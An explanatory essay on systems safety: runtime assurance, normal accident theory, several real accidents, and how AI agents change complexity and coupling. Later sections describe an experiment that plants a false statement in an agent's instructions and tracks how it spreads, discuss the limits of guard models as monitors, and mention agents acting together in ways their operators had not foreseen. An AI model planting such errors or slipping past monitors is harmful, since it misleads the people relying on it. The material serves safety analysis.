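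In runtime assurance, a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex one before the complex one breaches a safety limit. In a physical system there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one, so Sha's solution checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command. If it could, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

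Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is new and elaborate, while a second controller uses methods from the older 747 that engineers had used for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second one can handle. Since 2014 the US Air Force has also fitted F-16 fighters with a system that takes over from the pilot only when the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to avoid the ground, then rolls it upright and pulls it up. The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft in 2017, and later extended it to aircraft systems in general.

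A car makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose that a learned program, which works out its behaviour from data, is driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres.

A monitor continuously compares this distance with the gap. While the gap is larger, the learned program drives, well or badly. Before the gap falls below 90 metres, the monitor disconnects the program and applies the brakes. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the brakes and the switch between the two controllers, but they don't have to analyse the learned program.

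The engineers do have to allow for the worst the program could do just before the switch. The 90-metre figure assumes that the car holds its speed during the half second. If the program is accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the car reaches 31.5 metres per second and needs about 98 metres. If the monitor checks the gap ten times a second, the car also travels 3 metres between checks. The engineers must add these distances to the limit, but they don't need to know anything about the program to do so, because engine power limits how hard the car can accelerate. However, with each extra metre of margin, the monitor will interrupt the program more often when it is driving safely.

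### Where the guarantee runs out

A monitor that has been proved to calculate correctly can still fail if its readings are wrong. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who falsifies the speed sensor. If the car is doing 30 metres per second and the sensor reports 20, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 43 metres and doesn't act until the gap has shrunk to that. The car then hits the obstacle at about 24 metres per second. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 165 metres to stop, so a monitor that assumes a dry road will act too late even if the speed reading is correct. The monitor must also detect the obstacle. If it relies on a neural network to recognise obstacles in camera images, the system still depends on a part that nobody can analyse, which is now inside the monitor.

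Airliners have had accidents of this kind. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so software prevents pilots from using them until it detects that the aircraft has landed. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software kept the reversers locked. The crew expected the reversers to open as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, off the runway and into a highway embankment.

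The simple part must also keep working when the complex part fails. In 2013, batteries on two airliners malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system designed to blow smoke out if a battery failed, but in one of the incidents the battery fault also cut the power to that system.

Runtime assurance also requires a safe state that the system can reach in time. For a car this is usually standing still, although stopping on a railway crossing may not be safe. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the car is already too close for the monitor to help. An airliner can't stop in the air, so the 777 falls back on another way of flying. A missile defence battery may have no safe state, because a crew that can't tell whether an alarm is real risks disaster whether it fires or not.

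Monitors that are each safe can also interact badly. Two cars might be travelling at 30 metres per second, both with monitors that engineers have verified for stationary obstacles. The car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 56 metres. The one behind takes half a second to react and brakes at 6, so it needs 90 metres and will hit the first car unless it was at least 34 metres back. Its proof doesn't require that distance, because it covers only stationary obstacles and the car in front was moving.

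Leveson and Thomas report a real but harmless case. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ship's motion triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped while crews found enough tow trucks to clear the decks. The device was a very simple monitor that put each car into a state that was safe in a car park, but its designers had not considered ferries. To apply runtime assurance to a network of weapons, engineers would need to find limits that hold for the whole network, which would require the analysis they had hoped to avoid.

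### Safe components in AI systems

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (July 2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that most work on AI safety wrongly treats safety as a property of a component. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two things apart, such as harmful and harmless text. The title refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which helped shift attention from reckless drivers to the design of cars.

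They say that scores for bias, robustness or alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend) are useful but do not show that a system using the model is safe. One of their examples is a model that US health services used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used the past cost of patients' treatment to measure how ill they were. Less is spent on Black patients in the US than on others with the same illness, so the model underestimated their needs. The fault was in the requirements, as with the Mars lander, so a test of how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed it.

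Kroll and colleagues include filters and "guard models", which screen what another model produces, among the components that companies mistake for safety. These resemble Sha's monitor, which works because it is simple enough to verify and enforces a limit that engineers can write down, such as 90 metres. A guard model is usually another learned model, so it is hard to verify, and nobody can write down an equivalent limit for harmful text. It may still catch a great deal, but it may fail for the same reasons as the model it screens.

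They also dispute the idea that disasters in complex systems are unforeseeable. In the cases they review, including Challenger and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, people inside the organisation knew about the danger but the organisation did not act. They chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases cannot show how often this happens. But Perrow said much the same of most famous disasters since 1984. Ignored warnings are a problem for Leveson's approach as well as Perrow's, because a hazard analysis is useless if managers ignore it. Her answer is to include the managers in the analysis. In a model of NASA's plan to return to the Moon, Leveson and colleagues found that pressing to finish sooner made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone. This was a simulation, but NASA's managers found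 it persuasive.

Kroll and colleagues prefer rules that bind managers in advance, modelled on how large internet companies keep their services running. A company sets an "error budget", the amount of failure it will tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and once it has used those minutes, its engineers can hold back new features. Executives can overrule them, but the company deliberately makes that difficult. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that these companies aim for an acceptable amount of failure, whereas safety engineers try to prevent certain losses altogether. Downtime is also easy to count, unlike most of the harm an AI system might do.

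They refuse to discuss catastrophe caused by hypothetical future AI, arguing that it distracts from systems people use now. Systems safety does not require this restriction. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting an analysis before building the system, when changing the design costs least.

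## Whether complexity and tight coupling predict accidents

Leveson and Perrow agree that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely. In principle, researchers could check this claim by counting accidents.

No safety record can disprove Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* examines this problem. A comparative claim is easier to test: systems that are more complex and tightly coupled should have more accidents than similar systems that are less so. Researchers would need a way to score systems without knowing which ones had accidents, but Perrow scored whole industries by judgement. They would also need enough accidents to compare, and catastrophes are rare.

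They would also have to separate complexity from size. A plant with 2,000 valves will have about twice as many stuck valves as a plant with 1,000, even if no valve affects another. If interactions matter as much as Perrow thinks, accidents should more than double, because doubling the number of valves roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000. A constant number of accidents per valve would be evidence against his theory.

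### Refineries

Oil refineries suit this kind of comparison because there are many of them, they do similar work, and they have small failures much more often than disasters. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Frederick Wolf noted that Perrow's theory had been tested very few times since 1984, and set out a statistical test. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997.

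Wolf used the resources available to each refinery as an indicator related to coupling. This fits Perrow's list of signs, since spare staff, equipment and supplies give an organisation slack. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (p = .01). If the two were unrelated, about one in a hundred such studies would find a result at least that strong.

Wolf compared individual plants, which avoided Leveson's objection that Perrow treated every plant in an industry as alike. But a p-value does not measure how much resources matter. In a simple correlation across 70 sites, a p-value of .01 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.31, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between sites. Wolf also measured reliability, which Leveson stresses is not the same as safety.

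Other causes could produce the same pattern. A refinery with money to spare has more slack, but probably also newer equipment and better-trained staff. Breakdowns could also reduce slack, since a refinery that keeps breaking down earns less. And managers decide how much slack to pay for, so the result could support the high-reliability school as much as Perrow. The study provides some evidence that slack helps, but very little that accidents are inevitable without it.

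### Hopkins's objections

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins doubts that better statistics would fix the problems with normal accident theory. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too loosely defined to show which accidents belong in that category, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. He adds that later attempts to include power and group interests, such as Sagan's, replace the theory instead of extending it.

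Perrow concedes the first objection, since he excludes most of the famous disasters himself. The second is more serious. Perrow's book discusses repeated failures of a cargo door latch on the DC-10 airliner. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, John Downer (2010), a sociologist who mostly defends Perrow, reads the book as presenting these failures as normal accidents. He thinks they were component failures by Perrow's own definition, because everything depended on one latch. If sympathetic readers cannot agree on how to classify these failures, the number of normal accidents will depend on who classifies them.

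Downer replies that a normal accident is an ideal type, and that hard cases do not make the concept useless. That is reasonable for understanding how an accident happened, but it is less help in judging which of two systems is more dangerous.

Hopkins also complains that the theory offers little guidance on preventing accidents. He prefers explanations like his own account of the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia. According to Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), he stresses management's duty to carry out hazard and operability studies, in which a team systematically imagines everything that might go wrong in a plant. Esso had done this for some of the risks at Longford but not all. Downer answers that a theory can be true without being useful for prevention, and that if some accidents are unavoidable, people need to know that before they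 decide what to build.

### An accident in a simple structure

Downer thinks Perrow's category of unavoidable accidents is too small. Perrow held that careful organisations could in principle prevent component failure accidents. Downer's counter-example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. At 24,000 feet, an 18-foot length of the fuselage tore away, exposing the first-class passengers. The wind swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

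The cause was metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated stress. An airliner's skin stretches slightly each time the crew pressurises the cabin. Boeing's engineers knew this, but thought fatigue would not destroy an aircraft because cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Metal straps also divided the skin into panels ten inches square, so if it did split, the crack should turn at a strap and open a small flap that let the air out harmlessly. The design allowed for a crack up to 40 inches long.

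On flight 243, tiny cracks had formed around many rivet holes in the same row. Engineers had not thought such cracks could grow from invisible to 40 inches between inspections, but no single crack had to grow that far. If the holes are an inch apart and each has a crack on both sides, the cracks all meet when each reaches half an inch, and the whole row opens like a perforated page. The straps could not stop a split already longer than the design allowed.

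Boeing's engineers had expected the largest ruptures to come from broken engine blades, so they tested the fuselage by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life, without producing a major crack. But that fuselage was new and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, and a fault in the bonding between its metal sheets had let in salt water, which corroded the metal and strained the rivets. Boeing later tested an old airframe as well, but its sheets were properly bonded and it had not spent its service life in Hawaii.

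Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by an engineering assumption that was wrong even though people had good reason to believe it. Engineers cannot test every combination of age, climate and manufacturing defect for decades before selling an aircraft. They have to decide which conditions matter, using the same theory that the tests are meant to check.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
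|---|---|---|
| Source of the surprise | Small failures combine in an unexpected way | A reasonable belief about the technology is false |
| Where it is most likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Will the same accident happen again? | Probably not | Probably, until engineers correct the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little about the parts | Something new about how the technology behaves |

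Flight 243 is not a perfect example, because a more cautious airline might have prevented the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised Aloha's maintenance, although the airline said that it had complied with every regulation. Engineers did not know how suddenly cracks could join, but they already knew that the bonding on some early 737s could lead to cracks, and Aloha could have replaced the suspect joints on that basis. Still, Downer makes a good case that complexity is not the only obstacle to analysis, since experts had studied riveted aluminium sheets for decades and misjudged how they could fail.

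### Why airliners became safer

Perrow put aircraft in the complex, tightly coupled corner of his chart. Airlines have since become much safer, while their aircraft have gained software, sensors and automation. If complexity were the main influence on accident rates, those rates should have risen.

Perrow could reply that he had expected airlines to improve and had credited new materials with helping to make aircraft safe. Downer, by contrast, argues that airliners are safe because their designs change slowly and earlier crashes exposed the mistakes. He says manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composites because doing so meant giving up decades of knowledge about how aluminium bends, cracks and ages. He quotes a head of the US Federal Aviation Administration, who told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process". The high-reliability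 school would credit no-fault reporting of errors, and Leveson would credit better design.

These explanations are compatible, and the overall trend cannot show how much each contributed. Learning from a crash mainly helps if the same crash would otherwise happen again. In 1954, two de Havilland Comet jets broke up within four months because of cracks at the corners of their square windows. Investigators could not establish the cause of the first loss because the wreck was under water. After the second, they recovered the wreckage, found the cause and ended the problem. A true normal accident would teach them much less. The improvement in airline safety therefore suggests that most crashes were repeatable and that normal accidents were a small remainder, as Perrow and Hopkins both believe.

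Airlines also had good conditions for learning, with large fleets of similar aircraft, millions of flights and public investigations. A newly connected network of weapons has none of these. Its novelty would be a reason for concern on Downer's account, even if its design were simple.

### Software that its users did not help to design

Jeffrey Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that both Perrow and the high-reliability school start their analysis too late in a system's life. He studies how militaries buy software. Contractors usually follow the waterfall model, in which they write the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the program in that order. Its users have little say until testing, when changing the design is expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant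 decisions in the first, conceptual stage.

He describes three ways in which this can lead to accidents. Contractors build displays and controls that confuse people under stress. They fail to discover how crews will really use the system. And when users do report a danger, it is too late to redo the design. His example of poor communication is the Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud in 1991, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but had not prioritised it because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running that long.

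Ding tested his argument on three accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the two older theories: the USS Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot batteries' attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, and a collision involving the USS John S. McCain in 2017. He used process tracing, which means using documents and interviews to check whether events in each case unfolded as each theory predicted. He first looked for evidence that only his theory predicted, such as a known flaw that arose from how contractors developed the software, added no complexity and could not be fixed by training. He then asked whether the development process had itself produced the complexity or the badly prepared crews that the other theories treat as causes of accidents.

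He found that developers in all three cases had made little use of operators' experience in the early stages. He also found some support for Perrow, including Patriot radars that interfered with one another and produced tracks of missiles that did not exist.

Ding's fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force planned 2,627 flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which works with users to develop software in short cycles. When the tool began to fail under the load, the team consulted the planners and fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission, and that a mistake would have been less serious than in the other cases. He also doubts that a method without fixed requirements would suit nuclear command and control.

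The cases support Ding's account of how a poor development process can cause an accident, but they cannot show how much it raises the risk. He says that US military software typically follows the waterfall model, so most of the systems that never had a serious accident must have followed it too. He does not compare those systems with the ones that had serious accidents.

### The USS John S. McCain

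Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was travelling at 18 knots through the crowded Singapore Strait and overtaking a chemical tanker, the Alnic MC. The captain had let some of the crew rest instead of posting the extra watch that Navy policy required in such waters. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, three of his officers had raised the matter with him.

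The crew steered and set the engine speed from touch screens. Ding reports that the captain had got used to running this system in a backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automatic functions. Backup mode removed the safeguard that prevented one control station from taking over the steering without the agreement of another.

At 5.19 a.m. the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once. He ordered a second sailor, at the lee helm station beside him, to take over the throttles. The second sailor normally served on a cruiser with very different controls, and he had not slept that night. Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* gives the sequence that followed:

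- At 5:20:39, the steering moved to the lee helm station, although the crew had meant to move only the throttles. The helmsman had been holding the rudder about three degrees to the right against the current. It went to the centre, and the ship began to turn left.
- The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, and the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. But the transfer had separated the two throttles, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. It dropped to 44 revolutions a minute while the right one stayed at 87, which turned the ship left faster.
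- Shortly after 5.23, sailors in a compartment at the stern took over the steering to help. According to Naval Safety Command, their station was already set to 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard over. Control then passed back and forth between the stern and the bridge for 26 seconds.
- The bridge regained control and turned the rudder right less than a minute before impact. At 5.24 the tanker's bow opened a hole 28 feet across in the destroyer's side.

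The collision killed ten sailors, most of the people in a sleeping compartment that flooded in under a minute, and injured 48 others. The steering and engines worked throughout. A large red button on the bridge would have returned steering to the main station, but nobody pressed it because the crew thought it sent control to the stern. The Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’* cites the NTSB's finding that the ship could have steered clear until about 30 seconds before the collision if the bridge team had been watching the tanker.

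NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. The board also said the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. ProPublica found that the Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and throttle between two stations in backup mode. Ding adds that the Navy's own human-factors experts had no part in modernising the system. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews, found they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical throttles, and decided to bring those throttles back.

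Perrow's theory fits much of this accident. The controls interacted, so an order to slow down made the ship turn, and the crew could not work out why in the three minutes they had. But the coupling was tight because of the traffic. In open sea, the same confusion would only have taken the ship off course for a few minutes, and the captain could have made the change before entering the strait. The high-reliability school can point to the bridge team's lack of sleep, which averaged 4.9 hours. For Leveson, this is an accident in which no part broke and people acted on a mistaken belief about who was steering.

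This accident fits every theory, so it is poor evidence for choosing between them. A better test would compare the collision rates of ships with this bridge system and similar ships without it. gCaptain notes that the system had operated for years without a major incident, so the design did not make a collision likely on any one voyage.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. More than 50 million people were without power, some for 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and published its final report in March 2026.

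A grid has to keep its voltage within limits as well as match supply to demand. Part of the power flow in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, does no net work but affects the voltage. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

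In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes the first episode to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second was a familiar swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. Operators calmed both in the standard way, by reconnecting ten high-voltage lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors (devices that absorb reactive power). All three steps also raised the voltage.

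The collapse took less than 90 seconds. The times and losses below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise, and large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
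| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces begin to disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected helped to cause the next disconnection. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. If a plant absorbs 1 Mvar for every 5 MW it generates, disconnecting it at 500 MW removes 100 Mvar of absorption just when the grid needs more. The lines also carry less power, so the voltage rises further and the next plant disconnects.

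Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, and plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, so the margin was five kilovolts at most. Portugal's upper limit was 420. Some Spanish plants disconnected even below 435 because their owners had set the protective equipment incorrectly.

The last safeguard may have made things worse. As supply fell, automatic equipment cut off customers to restore the balance with demand. It did this as intended, but its designers had planned for a shortage of power and not for excess voltage. Bialek points out that cutting off customers lightened the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further.

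There is some evidence that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the blackout. ENTSO-E calls it the first of its kind in Europe, and its president told the BBC, "This is new territory." Bialek, an engineer at Imperial College London, says the direct cause was "overlooked interactions" between the swings and the voltage. He also says investigators still cannot explain many of the disconnections, because there is so little data from small wind and solar installations.

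But the weaknesses that made the interaction dangerous were not new. Bialek says that the rise in voltage "was NOT unexpected", and that Portugal and many other countries already required wind and solar plants to help control voltage. According to EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, Spain had also required these plants to have this ability for many years, but its grid operator did not plan to start using it until the end of 2025. Conventional power stations, which were supposed to control the voltage, often did less than the rules required and faced no penalty. Operators still had reactors in reserve, but they had to switch them on by hand and ran out of time. Power Magazine reports that the panel found the causes so similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe that it began by amending the recommendations from that investigation.

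Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* quotes a recording from 7 April 2025 in which a control centre in Seville warned the grid operator of a "brutal problem" with voltages. The caller was complaining that voltages were too low, so the recording is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that people knew the voltage was hard to control, but not that they expected it to rise uncontrollably.

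Spain's competition regulator (CNMC, 2026) says that the rules and mechanisms needed to secure the electricity supply already existed at the time. In April 2026 it opened proceedings against the grid operator and several power companies for alleged breaches, which they may still disprove.

Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but linear, so the blackout does not confirm his chart. He could fairly reply that the grid has changed. Bialek describes how software-controlled converters are replacing heavy spinning generators, and says engineers do not understand well how the converters' controls affect one another. This would move the grid towards the complex side of the chart. But if analysts move the grid only after an accident, the chart has not predicted that accident. A useful test would be to score Europe's national grids for complexity and coupling now, and then see which of them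 fail.

Probably no one could have predicted the exact chain of events on 28 April, but preventing it did not require predicting it. In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of equipment to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and it would have worked regardless of which plant disconnected first.

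## What AI adds to complexity and coupling

The converters that pushed the Spanish grid towards the complex side of Perrow's chart run on ordinary control software rather than AI. AI could move a system along either axis. It raises interactive complexity if it makes unplanned interactions more common or harder to see, and it tightens coupling if it leaves less time or slack between one event and the next. Either effect can occur without the other. A program that reads medical scans may work in a way nobody can explain, but doctors often have days to question its answer. Electricians can explain how a circuit breaker works, but it acts in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene.

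### Opaque parts and complex systems

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argues from a legal perspective that networked AI meets both of Perrow's conditions. On complexity, he cites estimates that ordinary software contains 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code, which would mean at least 15,000 in a program of a million lines. Machine learning makes errors harder to trace. When a learned program gives a wrong answer, the operators may be unable to tell whether the cause is a faulty sensor, biased training data, a virus or an input designed to deceive it.

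Maas also expects operators to learn less from near misses, because nobody knows what a near miss looks like inside such a program. People could trace the 1962 false alarm at Volk Field to a bear and a wiring error. But a neural network that nearly gives a wrong answer still gives the right one, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) uses machine translation to show how AI can remove the places where people used to check for errors. Older translation programs worked in stages, such as labelling the parts of speech, replacing the words and then adding the right endings. Developers could inspect the result of each stage and stop an error before it reached the next. A modern neural network translates in a single step, so developers can inspect only the finished text. In one case the paper mentions,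 a program translated "Good morning" as "Attack them", and police arrested an innocent man.

They also point to size. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Size is weaker evidence because Perrow wrote about interactions between parts, not size. A translation program running by itself is a single part, however opaque it is. It shows one of his eight signs of complexity, limited understanding, but not proximity, shared connections or interacting controls, which depend on what people connect it to. The argument from opacity also does not apply to AI that follows written rules, as Reichberg pointed out about Aegis.

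Bianchi and colleagues add two properties of AI that Perrow's chart leaves out. The first is availability. Anyone with a computer can download a model, whereas few organisations can build a reactor, so AI accidents could begin in far more places. The second, which they call incompleteness, is that models normally work only up to a certain level of accuracy. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time. If a task needed five programs that were each right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Perrow's accidents require several small failures to coincide, and components with this error rate fail often.

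### Whether AI tightens coupling

Bianchi and colleagues placed the AI of 2023 in the same corner of the chart as universities, complex but loosely coupled, because few systems fed the output of one model into another. They expected this to change. A conference panellist had suggested combining a self-driving car with a language model so that the car could explain its actions. They said the language model would need a connection to the brakes and steering for this to work as intended. As a remedy, they proposed a confirmation screen that would require a person's approval before the system acted.

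An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Developers have quickly begun to connect agents in chains and teams, using standard software, and each agent works on what the previous one produced.

In 2018, Maas thought that some AI was already tightly coupled, more because of where people used it than how they connected it. On a battlefield, in cyberspace or in high-speed trading, whoever reacts first gains an advantage, so operators have an incentive to remove the pauses in which someone could notice an error. They must also act on incomplete information that an opponent may have falsified. Perrow had objected to safeguards, and Maas applied the same objection to the automatic monitors and shutdown mechanisms that developers build into AI systems.

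Both arguments imply that coupling depends on the system in which an AI is installed, not on the AI itself. The same image-recognition program is loosely coupled in a photo archive and tightly coupled in a car's braking system. Placing "AI" at a single point on Perrow's chart is therefore no more useful than placing all nuclear plants at one point.

### An imaginary adviser on war

In *Technology and tactics*, a paper on the decision to use military force, Assaad and Williams (2026) divide complexity into three kinds. Interactive and nonlinear complexity means that parts affect one another, so an error may have effects that are hard to trace back to it. Software complexity is the difficulty of knowing how a machine-learning program reached its output. Dynamic complexity comes from the speed and scale at which AI develops, spreads and takes in data.

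As far as they know, no government yet uses an AI decision-support system for this purpose, except indirectly through intelligence work. They therefore invent one, drawing on the Cuban missile crisis and other real events. It works as follows:

1. Sensors in many places record missile launches, weapons fire and traffic on strategic routes. Models that learned from labelled examples look for departures from peacetime conditions.
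2. A second set of models, which learned without labels, searches intelligence data, news reports, policy papers and transcripts for anything unusual.
3. The system combines the two results into a threat analysis for the leader.
4. The same threat analysis goes to a third set of models. These combine it with maps, lists of military resources and the enemy's main movements, and suggest plans for using force.
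5. The leader considers all this alongside the advice of human staff, and is free to ignore the system.

The weak point is the model of enemy movements, which was trained on data that people had collected and labelled for civilian purposes, presumably in peacetime. Assaad and Williams took this detail from their account of Lavender, an Israeli targeting tool. In a crisis, the enemy may behave in ways that the training data doesn't cover. The model could then give the wrong location for enemy forces, and a plan based on that error might look likely to succeed. As with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, this could happen without any part breaking.

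Timing can cause a similar error. Some sensors report within seconds, while an intelligence report may pass through several offices before it reaches the system. Suppose a convoy is moving at 40 kilometres an hour. A minute-old satellite image shows it close to its current position, while a three-hour-old report puts it 120 kilometres away. A system that treats both as current could count two convoys.

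The design also contains what Perrow called a common-mode connection, because both the leader and the planning models use the threat analysis from step 3. A false alarm in step 1 would produce an analysis that reports a threat and a plan that responds to it. The leader might take the agreement between the two as confirmation that the threat is real, as officers did in 1961 when every line to the early-warning radars went dead at once.

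This is a good account of how AI could add complexity, but it has less on coupling. The leader has to decide before anyone acts on the advice, and could have days to do so or, after a missile warning, only minutes. Those time limits come from the weapons, not the AI. Dynamic complexity mostly describes how fast the technology is changing, which makes rules and training data go out of date, so it isn't coupling either.

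Assaad and Williams offer the reassurance that an AI system's unpredictability stays within the limits of its purpose and capabilities. For example, an AI adviser with no connection to the missiles cannot launch them. These limits are much looser for agents with general abilities. In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, many agents acted together in ways their operators had not foreseen. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites this evaluation in its account of how behaviour spreads among agents.

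### How errors spread among agents

Maas, Bianchi and colleagues, and Assaad and Williams all argue from judgement and examples. Since 2025 researchers have also run experiments on groups of agents.

For *From Spark to Fire* (2026), they planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a group. They then counted what share of the agents had adopted it after each message. Where the agents worked in a chain, the error advanced one step at a time. Agents that heard from several others faced a greater risk, because each repetition was another chance to be convinced. In a simplified version of the model, each message that carries the error convinces the recipient with probability *p*, so the chance that at least one of *n* messages does so is

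1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 20 per cent, the chance that at least one message succeeds is 49 per cent with three messages and 89 per cent with ten. All ten senders may have got the error from the same place, but the recipient cannot easily tell. As with an infection, the error spreads widely if each agent that adopts it passes it on to more than one other on average.

The experiment measured how readily an error spreads through a network, but not how often errors arise. It also placed the error in the agents' instructions, where they are most likely to accept it because they normally treat instructions as authoritative.

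Errors can also shrink as they pass between agents, because an agent that receives a false statement may correct it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracked both possibilities in 250 runs with chains of two agents and 250 with chains of three, and scored the 1,250 outputs for factual errors. It also tested chains of five and seven agents, and whether later agents corrected, repeated or worsened false facts planted early on.

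*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) goes further and tries to predict how errors will spread. It measures how each agent responds to errors by itself, then combines the measurements according to how the agents are connected. In the simplest case, if three agents in a row pass on 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the errors they receive, about 9 per cent of errors get through all three (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2). Across several models and workflows, the method captured how strongly errors spread in one arrangement compared with another, and it helped the researchers decide where to add corrections.

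This is evidence that people can analyse such groups at least partly. A designer could use the method to choose the safer of two arrangements. But a relative score does not give the probability of failure, and the measurements cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to test.

### Ten agents that count as one and a half

People often add agents so that one will catch another's mistakes. This works only if they make different mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested the idea with ten copies of the same model, which bet on the answers to 50 questions. One agent alone was right 70.2 per cent of the time. The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 5.2 points, so the extra nine agents brought no detectable benefit.

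The agents' errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. The number of independent forecasters to which *N* agents with correlation *ρ* are equivalent is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

For ten agents this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4. A thousand agents would count as about 1.47, which is close to the limit of 1/0.68 for any number of agents. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) derives a similar limit for financial markets, where shared errors do not average out however many agents take part. The correlation varied between families of models, from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral.

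This is again a severe common-cause failure. If each copy is wrong on 30 per cent of questions, a correlation of 0.68 means that a second copy will be wrong on about 78 per cent of the questions the first gets wrong (0.30 + 0.68 × 0.70). An unrelated forecaster of the same quality would be wrong on only 30 per cent of them. A copy acting as a checker might do better, because checking an answer differs somewhat from producing one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agreement between copies is misleading, because a shared error looks like a consensus.

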